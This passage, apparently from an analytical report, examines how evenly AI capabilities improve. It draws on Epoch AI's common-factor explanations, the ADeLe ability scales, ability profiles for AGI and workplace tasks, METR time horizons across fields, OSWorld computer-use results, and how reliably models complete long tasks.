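Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, many independent abilities each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers fund work on all of the abilities at once.

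An AI system's skill at one task has not always extended to others. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a skill that nobody trains, such as following an obscure type of craft pattern. In the deep world, each more capable model should be better at it without targeted effort, while in the contingent world, performance should stay roughly the same until a developer works on it. Reality may lie in between, with untrained skills improving more slowly than trained ones.

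Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though Epoch AI notes that training on this data could also improve other skills. Controlled comparisons of targeted training can test this more directly than leaderboards can.

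Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure its questions have not leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make models look worse at untrained skills than they are.

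The test should also compare models of similar age. Otherwise, a positive result could just mean that developers started training the skill after the older models were released. Epoch AI already plots models' scores on a newer benchmark with 21 objectives against the scores the ECI predicts. In such a test, the slope is more informative than the average score. A slope near zero on an unfamiliar task would favour the contingent explanation, and a steep slope would favour the deep explanation. Researchers would need to estimate this slope separately, because the ECI's method allows only positive slopes.

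Profiles could become more or less even under either explanation. A single underlying ability could raise spatial skill much more slowly than mathematics, as in the slow case above, and developers who pay for each skill separately could spend the most on the weakest. But the explanation matters for counting copies as workers, because most jobs include some tasks too obscure for any developer to train. In the deep world, the next model would be better at those tasks anyway, while in the contingent world every copy would keep failing at them until someone paid for the training.

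## Which cognitive abilities lag, and are they catching up?

Factor analysis can miss a weakness that all models share, so some researchers list abilities first and then measure every model on all of them. Three teams have published such profiles since early 2025. All three found large gains in reasoning or planning, but they found different weaknesses, mainly because their lists differ.

### How ADeLe measures an ability

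*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, each rated for how much it demands on 18 dimensions. Eleven dimensions are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, spatio-physical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five are kinds of knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

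The ratings run from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or above. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In most fields of knowledge, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the questions using written guidelines with three example questions for every level. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

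To find a model's ability on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues sort the questions by their level on that dimension and drop any question that has a higher level on another one. They work out how often the model is right at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(slope × (demand level − ability)))

A model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, and it got 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Adding other models to the comparison would not change its ability either, although it can change the results of a factor analysis.

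The ratings do capture much of what makes a question hard for a model. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate from the ratings alone whether a model would answer correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This fell to 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on new benchmarks. Most of the drop to 75% came from models that reason at length, so the ratings describe the newest type of model in the study least well.

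They also cover some abilities thinly. According to the ADeLe Team's project page, *ADeLe v1.0*, more than a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, while only 34 come from the task labelled "spatial". Questions from other tasks can also demand spatial reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that most benchmarks required none.

### What model size and longer reasoning each improve

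Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, and was high in very large models and lower in small ones, including distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and quantities. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at questions about other people's minds, even when they had only 7 billion parameters. The result about other people's minds is tentative because it is based on only about 300 questions.

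Making a model larger brought diminishing returns. Among the Llama models, going from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the share of correct answers from 22% to 38%. Going from 90 billion to 405 billion raised it only from 65% to 68%, and the ability scores of those two models also differed little. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's R1 got 75% right, beating the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The two models also differ in their developers and training data, so reasoning may not account for the whole advantage.

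These results suggest that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improves every ability equally. Spatio-physical reasoning may need both, since the small distilled models did poorly at it even though they reasoned at length. It might therefore lag in a model that was only enlarged or only trained to reason.

### Have the weak dimensions caught up over time?

A trend analysis from 2026 plotted the ADeLe scores of 21 models against their release dates. It combined the 18 dimensions into ten groups and, for each group, fitted a straight line to the scores of the models that had matched or beaten every earlier one. Scores rose in every group, with no sign of a plateau. The line fitted well in every group except perhaps attention, which covers finding specific details in a text. The best models are now above level 5 in all ten groups.

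The result for answering time agrees with METR's finding that time horizons grow exponentially. Above the lowest levels, each level of answering time represents about ten times as much human working time as the one before, so a linear rise in level means exponential growth in hours. Questions at level 5 would take a competent person at least 16 hours.

For the other dimensions, the slopes of the lines can't show whether weak abilities are catching up, because a level doesn't mean the same thing on each. Level 5 in spatio-physical reasoning includes writing instructions for assembling a complex machine, and nobody has established that this ability is as rare among people as graduate-level chemistry. Gaining one level a year on both dimensions could therefore mean fast progress relative to people on one and slow progress on the other.

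A human reference point gives a fairer comparison. The analysis used 183 questions from the TIMSS school tests to estimate how 13-to-14-year-olds at about the top 20% mark would perform, but could do this for only seven of the ten groups of abilities. The best models overtook these students in all seven between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so the last ability lagged the first by no more than about a year. That lag is small, but the student level is a fairly low bar and the questions were all written.

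The analysis also leaves out much of what people use AI for, because the models worked without tools and saw no images. The data include no Claude models. No question has a rating above 5, so any score above that is an extrapolation. The curve-fitting method assumes that every model would fail completely at an imaginary level 20, and it gives this assumption half the weight. If a model answered everything correctly up to level 5, a curve that dropped almost anywhere between 5 and 20 would fit its results. The recent part of the trend is therefore less certain than the straight lines make it look.

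Another problem is that ADeLe's scoring method will tend to make an uneven model look more even. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. It fails a question rated 4 for formal sciences and 3 for natural sciences because it doesn't know a fact about chemistry. ADeLe counts the failure against formal sciences, where the question has its highest rating, and ignores it when scoring natural sciences. The failure therefore makes the strong ability look weaker than it is and doesn't lower the score for the weak one.

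### A test based on human intelligence research

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult's range and level of cognitive ability. It scores models on ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account in psychology of how human mental abilities are organised. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum total of 100.

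| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Several of GPT-4's weakest abilities improved a great deal in GPT-5. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points and hearing from 0 to 6, while general knowledge, already strong, gained only one point. But GPT-5 still scored 0 for storing new memories. A model can use information in a long prompt, but this doesn't give it a lasting memory that carries what it learned into later conversations.

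Whether this profile became more even depends on the memory storage score. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, which suggests that unevenness grew, but without memory storage it barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.62. Scores are also capped at 10 points, so they don't show how far an ability exceeds an educated adult's, and the true spread could have grown more.

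The ADeLe Team objects that percentages like these don't use general scales of difficulty. An easier set of visual tests would have raised the visual score without any change in the model. The zero for memory storage is more informative than the exact sizes of the other gains, because the models basically lacked that ability.

### Which abilities are weakest for work?

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) built on ADeLe to help employers decide which tasks to give to AI. The study began with a different list of 18 abilities, chosen because most jobs rely on them. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much each of 19,535 questions demanded each ability. The researchers dropped two abilities, attention and remembering to do something later, because the raters did not agree about them. They merged the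 remaining 16 into eight because many questions demanded the same abilities together.

Their scoring method deals better with uneven profiles. For each ability a question needs, they subtract the demand level from the model's capability to get a margin. They then combine the margins with a formula that gives most weight to the worst one:

combined margin = −log(average of e^(−margin))

In the earlier example, the model has a margin of +2 in formal sciences and −2 in natural sciences. A plain average would be 0, as if the strength cancelled out the weakness. This formula gives about −1.3, so the model will probably struggle, and the method can trace the failure to natural sciences.

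Prunty and colleagues tested six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. The table gives the average for all six, followed by the Google models. A score one point higher means that the model can handle demands one level higher.

| Ability | Average of six | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | 5.59 | 2.95 | 6.12 | 6.25 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 4.32 | 4.18 | 4.79 |
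| Language | 4.02 | 4.07 | 4.96 | 5.03 |
| Combining information and self-control | 3.70 | 2.91 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 3.06 | 2.93 | 2.67 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 2.31 | 2.37 | 4.25 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | −0.51 | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 1.58 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Factual memory, social cognition and language are the strongest abilities on average. Object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) is the weakest, followed by instrumental reasoning (working out how objects and actions can bring about a result) and then action planning.

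Planning improved most clearly at the top of the Gemini range, from 2.37 in Gemini 3 Flash to 4.25 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3 Flash planned no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the gain may have more to do with the Pro model than with newer models in general. Both Gemini 3 models were much better than 2.5 Flash at combining information, but made no such progress on object permanence. The OpenAI systems had a similar pattern, with planning rising from 0.03 in GPT-4o mini to 1.63 in the later o4-mini, while object permanence stayed close to zero in both.

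Gemini 2.5 Flash is a poor starting point for measuring a trend. It got 45% of all questions right, less than the older GPT-4o mini, and scored far lower on factual memory than any other system in the study. Its higher score for object permanence could mean that newer models got worse at this, but one unusual set of scores is weak evidence for that.

The gaps between abilities also depend heavily on the statistical model. Nearly every question needs both factual memory and action planning, and the six systems got 59% of the factual memory questions and 57% of the planning questions right. The method infers from patterns across thousands of questions which ability caused each failure. Its estimates for planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence are the hardest to separate from those for other abilities. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known abilities,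 and it recovered them fairly well. But the simulation used the same rule for combining abilities as the analysis, so it can't show that real AI systems follow that rule. The systems got only 46% of the questions that needed object permanence right, which is some direct evidence of a weakness there.

The table does not compare models with people. Prunty and colleagues intended level 1 to be a demand most adults would meet and level 5 one that few would, but did not test this. They also warn that the same level may not be equally hard across abilities. The high scores for factual memory are also extrapolations, because no question reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities.

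### How much does the choice of abilities matter?

Reasoning improved in two of the three sets of profiles. Zhou and colleagues found gains in models that reason at length, and Hendrycks and colleagues between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the workplace study, instrumental reasoning did not generally improve. GPT-4o mini scored 2.05, higher than the later o4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Spatial reasoning improved steadily in the trend analysis of ADeLe scores, at least on written questions. Planning is harder to judge because most of the evidence for a large gain comes from one Gemini model.

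Weakness in dealing with the physical world recurs across these results. The small ADeLe models have low spatial ability, GPT-5 has a visual score of 4 out of 10, and the workplace study found poor object permanence. These are different abilities, since a model could keep track of a hidden object in a story and still misread a picture. Tests that use images and movement can examine this weakness more directly.

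Which abilities appear to lag can depend on which ones a study measures, and memory is the clearest example. Storing new memories is GPT-5's worst ability according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but ADeLe has no dimension for it. Prunty and colleagues included memory for events, and the systems they tested did moderately well. However, they tested models without external memory, so the events presumably had to be in the question itself, and a model can pass that kind of test without retaining the events afterwards.

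Scoring several abilities together can hide a weakness in one of them just as easily as not testing it. Prunty and colleagues group spatial reasoning with planning, mental simulation and remembering how to do things, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's large gain in that group doesn't show whether its spatial reasoning improved. ADeLe scores spatial reasoning separately but has no dimension for planning.

The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of abilities is "not that relevant" if researchers use those abilities to build models that predict performance and then keep the dimensions that help. That is reasonable when the aim is prediction, because different lists can contain much the same information about a question. But which ability is weakest still depends on which abilities the list names and which it combines. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues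 (2026) acknowledge that culture shapes every such list.

To count copies of an AI as workers, a sensible list of abilities would start with what jobs require. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered for their main activities. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and remembering how to do things ranked highly for almost every activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best match for all 18 activities in the main analysis, largely because of its planning ability. But this ranking only compares AI systems with one another, so it doesn't show whether the best one could do the work.

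Employees seldom chose object permanence, the ability on which the systems did worst. The weakness may hardly matter in an office. Another explanation, from Prunty and colleagues, is that people use such abilities without noticing and so don't think to mention them. Software can sometimes compensate, for example by keeping a record of things the model can no longer see. But an employer has to know about the weakness first, and job descriptions rarely list abilities that every adult has.

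## Do weak task types improve as fast as strong ones?

ADeLe's levels are not comparable across abilities. Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they measure every type of task in minutes of human work. In July 2025, METR used them to compare software with science questions, mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Computer use was far behind the strongest fields but improved at a similar rate, while self-driving improved much more slowly.

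### From success rates to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. Their method assumes that a model's odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the length of a task doubles. In a form equivalent to the one that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the formula is:

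ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = slope × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

The slope measures how strongly success depends on task length. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes.

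Researchers can estimate both the slope and the horizon if they have results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups of tasks. But many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. For these, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* assumes a slope of 0.6 and searches for the horizon that would produce the published score. It also corrects for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. On METR's own software tasks, the horizon estimates from this shortcut were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

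### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes that doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group, so fast growth was not peculiar to METR's test.

Computer use means operating ordinary programs and websites as a person does, for example by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those of the stronger fields but grew at a similar rate, and METR put it about two years behind. These figures are consistent, because a fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

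Self-driving was the slow exception, with a time horizon that doubled about every 20 months. At that pace a horizon grows 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every four months. METR took the self-driving data from a website that tracks how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving software travels before the driver has to take over. It converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

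Tesla's slow progress is weak evidence about the best self-driving systems. Tesla owners may use the self-driving software mainly where they expect it to work. METR thought that Waymo, a rival, was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the data needed to measure its progress. Tesla's system is also specialised, so its results are weak evidence about the capability profile of a general-purpose model. They do show that performance on one type of task can improve steadily for years, but more slowly than performance on software tasks.

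The method makes no sense for some tasks, such as answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that small drop would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder. METR ran a small model on 3,000 video questions, found no clear relationship between its success and the length of the relevant footage, and left video out of the main comparison.

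### Different levels, similar slopes

In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR researcher Joel Becker interprets the comparison as showing that AI's ability differs greatly between fields but improves at a similar rate. He does not think this is literally true, but he considers it a useful starting point. By default, he would also expect writing quality, research taste and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems to improve at a similar pace, doubling every three to seven months, though he offers no measurements for those skills.

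The doubling times described as "similar" vary widely. Over two years, a time horizon grows 16-fold if it doubles every six months and about 4,000-fold if it doubles every two months. Some of the variation in METR's doubling times is probably noise, but real differences of that size would quickly change which skills lag. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the comparison, wrote while preparing it that the rate of increase varied significantly between fields.

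Becker also suggests why the pattern might not hold. He informally divides progress into pre-training, which improves performance across the board, and later training, which developers aim at particular types of problem. He suspects that the tasks in METR's tests increasingly resemble those developers train on, because both need to be easy to check automatically. If so, progress on a more representative set of tasks would be slower than the measured progress.

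METR similarly worries that researchers may create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave slow fields out of its comparison of nine benchmarks. Those benchmarks also include almost nothing from management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR counted only one benchmark with short horizons, the computer-use test OSWorld, so it could not tell whether lagging fields usually catch up or stagnate.

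Many of the human times were rough estimates too. For one mathematics test, Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For a programming test, he relied on his memory of how long similar problems took him when preparing for job interviews. If he overestimated all the times by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling times would still be correct. Errors that differ between short and long tasks would also distort the doubling times, and METR found its trends fairly sensitive to the assumed spread of task lengths.

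The rate for computer use also relies on an assumed slope of 0.6, because METR had no task-by-task results for OSWorld. If the true slope were 1.2, the same rise in scores would represent half as many doublings. METR saw this kind of error on the programming test, where the shortcut gave a higher growth rate than the full method because the true slope was well above 0.6.

The history of game-playing AI suggests that weak fields may not follow strong ones closely. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Anson Ho (2025) repeats a colleague's estimate that a time-horizon analysis based on chess would have given AI a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s. Computers beat the best human players at chess in 1997 but not at Go until 2016. Those were specialised programs, whereas one language model can learn many tasks at once, so the lags between its skills may be shorter.

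### Computer use since 2025

OSWorld has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu Linux desktop, and people take a median of about two minutes per task. In the original 2024 evaluation, people scored 72.36% and the best model scored 12.24%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Progress since then has been fast. The scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies results checked by the OSWorld team. Yutori makes its own computer-use agent, but these are not its tests.

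| | Date of test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2024 | 72.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

The first verified result above the human score came in December 2025, from a system that combined two models and chose among ten attempts. Single models passed the human score in April 2026. Ho had expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025, but verified results didn't reach that level until about seven months later.

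Some of the improvement in such tables comes from higher step limits and changes to the software that connects a model to the computer, rather than from better models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Anthropic replaced its original score of 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview after revising the connecting software, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev.

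METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the pace of improvement on OSWorld. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 17 months before the test of Claude Fable 5. If every OSWorld task were the same length and the slope were 0.6, the rise from 35.8% to 86.0% would represent four doublings, or one about every four months. METR (2026) puts the doubling time for software at 131 days for models since 2023, also just over four months. But the slope is uncertain, and a slope of 1.2 would mean a doubling every eight or nine months.

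### A longer test replaced the old one

As agents passed the human score on OSWorld, its developers published a much harder test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one of them, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, matching receipts with bank records and finding personal details in an earlier report. A new email can change the task partway through, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about inconsistent evidence.

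The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met every requirement on 20.6% of these tasks, though it had scored 83.5% on the old test. With partial credit it earned 54.8%, so it often did much of the work without finishing. An attempt cost about $72 on average, or roughly $350 per completed task.

The low score on the new test is consistent with continued progress, because the tasks are much longer. With METR's usual slope and correction for human failures, Opus 4.8's 83.5% on the old test implies a horizon of about 17 minutes, and its 20.6% on the new test implies about 20 minutes. The agreement between two such different tests gives some support to the assumed slope. With a slope of 1.2, the estimates would be about 7 and 44 minutes.

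The formula fits individual parts of the new test less well. A 20-minute horizon would mean about 38% success on a 35-minute task, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are somewhat weaker than Opus 4.8, completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. The new tasks may be harder than their length suggests, so the horizon may be shorter than 20 minutes.

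These estimates can show whether computer use was catching up with software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's OSWorld score implies a horizon of about 1.3 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post critical of METR's method, gives the model's software horizon as 59 minutes, about 45 times as long. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of 719 minutes, 36 to 42 times the computer-use estimate for the newer Opus 4.8. The ratio for Opus 4.8 alone is probably higher, since its software horizon is presumably longer than Opus 4.6's.

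The ratio therefore seems to have changed little, as the same-slope hypothesis predicts. Computer use passed the human score on short tasks because its horizon grew, while the software horizon stayed about the same number of doublings ahead. If the computer-use horizon was 20 minutes in mid-2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours in about a year and a half. If it doubled every eight months, it would take about three years.

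The reasons for failure also changed. The original OSWorld paper reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined, even when the agent had planned the right steps. On the new test, agents usually operated the programs well but forgot instructions, missed new information or did not check their work. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from difficulty staying coherent over long tasks, and less of it from difficulty operating a computer.

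### Newer results, and less familiar computers

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have kept rising, though the size of the increase is hard to measure. The table shows results Steel.dev had collected by November 2026. Strict scores count only fully completed tasks.

| | Who ran the test | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 researchers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
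| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its developer | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The August release of the benchmark changed some of the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic changed both again for its test of Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark but did not develop either model, so its results are better evidence of progress than the companies' own figures. If Snorkel's test of Opus 5 was about as hard as the June version, the model's 31.4% score would imply a horizon of roughly 39 minutes, almost twice the estimate for Opus 4.8.

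OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the best performance on computer use for the company's newest model of September 2026. The reported score of 72.6% covers only the tasks that can run offline, so it can't be fairly compared with Fable 5.1's score. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same subset. The speedup matters because it makes each copy of the model more valuable. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a 2025 study of the original OSWorld found that agents took longer than people.

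Progress is also uneven within computer use. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in November on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The tasks took people just over three minutes on average. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of them, while people completed 77.3%.

On Linux, all three frontier models did better than people. On macOS, the best agent completed 54.2% of the tasks, about 26 percentage points below people, and on iOS 41.7%, about 34 points below. Most people who can use one kind of computer can learn another fairly quickly, so these differences are a clear example of uneven capabilities.

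Linux is also the system OSWorld runs on. Developers have had years to improve their agents on that test, and according to *cua-speedrun*, they often train computer-use models in large numbers of automatically checked environments. This may explain much of the advantage on Linux, though Shen and colleagues did not test this. Phones also require different actions, such as turning an on-screen wheel to select a date. In either case, OSWorld scores overstate how far agents have caught up with people at computer use in general.

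Computer use is a favourable example of a weak skill because it is commercially valuable and software can check many of its results automatically. Developers might give less attention to a weak skill without those advantages, and how fast computer use improves would then be a poor guide to that skill's progress.

### Is every doubling an equal gain?

The same-slope hypothesis is less informative if some doublings take much more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 software tasks.

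One study replaced the logarithm of the time a task takes humans in the basic formula with a flexible curve estimated from the results of 26 AI models. The curve can be steep where longer tasks are much harder for AI and flat where they are not. The study's predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fitting were better than those of the usual straight-line method on all 12 measures, though some of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

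The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was not much harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The longer range also contains few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 between one and four hours in the version of the test that METR used in 2025.

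If computer-use tasks follow a similar curve, progress in computer use looks less favourable compared with software. The computer-use horizon grew from about 1 minute to about 20 minutes, mostly within the flat range, while the software horizon grew from 1 hour to 12 hours, where each doubling represents more improvement. The gap in ability could therefore have grown even if the ratio between the horizons stayed the same. However, Nguyen and Fithian studied only software, and the flat range may reflect the particular tasks that METR chose.

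The critics accept METR's main result for software, that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their own ability scores for the models, which do not rely on the straight-line assumption, match METR's trend almost exactly after rescaling. They object mainly to treating every tenfold increase in time horizon as the same amount of progress.

### Extending the comparison to other fields

METR still refers readers to its 2025 study for fields outside software, while other researchers have applied the method to individual tests. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted horizons to mathematical programming problems. It also used a second formula, in which success falls exponentially with the time humans take. The two formulas ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. According to the study, the results depend on the choice of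 tasks and people, so they are not fixed properties of a model.

Missing human times are the main obstacle to a broader comparison. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to fill them in by estimating how hard each task is for AI and converting that difficulty into human time, using METR's tasks to set the conversion. This may work well for tasks that resemble METR's, but it has a serious drawback for measuring unevenness. If AI is unusually bad at some type of task, the method will tend to overestimate how long the task takes people, which hides the weakness.

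Researchers will need to time people directly in more fields to settle the question. Even then, a time horizon may not suit every job. Nguyen and Fithian note that a 2026 study of labour-market tasks found that how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds at it.

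## Can models stay coherent and reliable over long work?

A model that finishes a day-long task once may not finish it every time, and a model that does well on day-long tasks may still lose track of its goal in a job that lasts for weeks. Time horizons mainly measure how long a task a model can finish at all. Researchers run the same task several times to see how often the model repeats a success. They use simulated businesses and very large projects to test whether it keeps to its goal, but the evidence from these is much more limited.

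A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand copies of a model could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### If every step carries the same risk

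The simplest account of long work treats a task as a chain of equal steps. The AI gets each step right with the same probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest chain it can manage:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 99% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
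|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete about ten times as many steps in a row with the same reliability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing. Short tests could also hide unevenness, because two skills with accuracies of 99% and 99.9% look almost equal despite the tenfold difference in the length of work they support.

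The ratio between the 50% and 80% columns is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.8), or about 3.1, whatever the accuracy per step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute, its 50% time horizon is a half-life, so an AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under the same assumption, an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon of only about seven minutes.

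### Is the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shrinking?

Kwa and colleagues at METR found in 2025 that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. METR's usual formula gives the same ratio when its slope is 0.6. Estimates for individual models vary more.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | | | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
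| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at least 5.2 |

If Opus 4.5's risk of failure had been constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes instead of 27. But the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from less than two hours to 21 hours. When METR retested the model on a larger set of tasks, the interval was still about three to twelve hours.

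The ratio does not seem to be shrinking, and the differences in the table may be mostly noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which fits a separate slope for each AI, with one that gives every AI the same slope and therefore the same ratio. The shared slope predicted the results of left-out tasks better on all but one of 12 measures. Kwa and colleagues also found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 days at 50% and 213 at 80%.

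The tasks that models can complete reliably are therefore getting longer at about the same pace as the tasks they complete half the time. If the ratio is 5 and task length doubles every four months, a model would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about nine months after a model first reached 50%. An employer who needs 99% success would wait considerably longer.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

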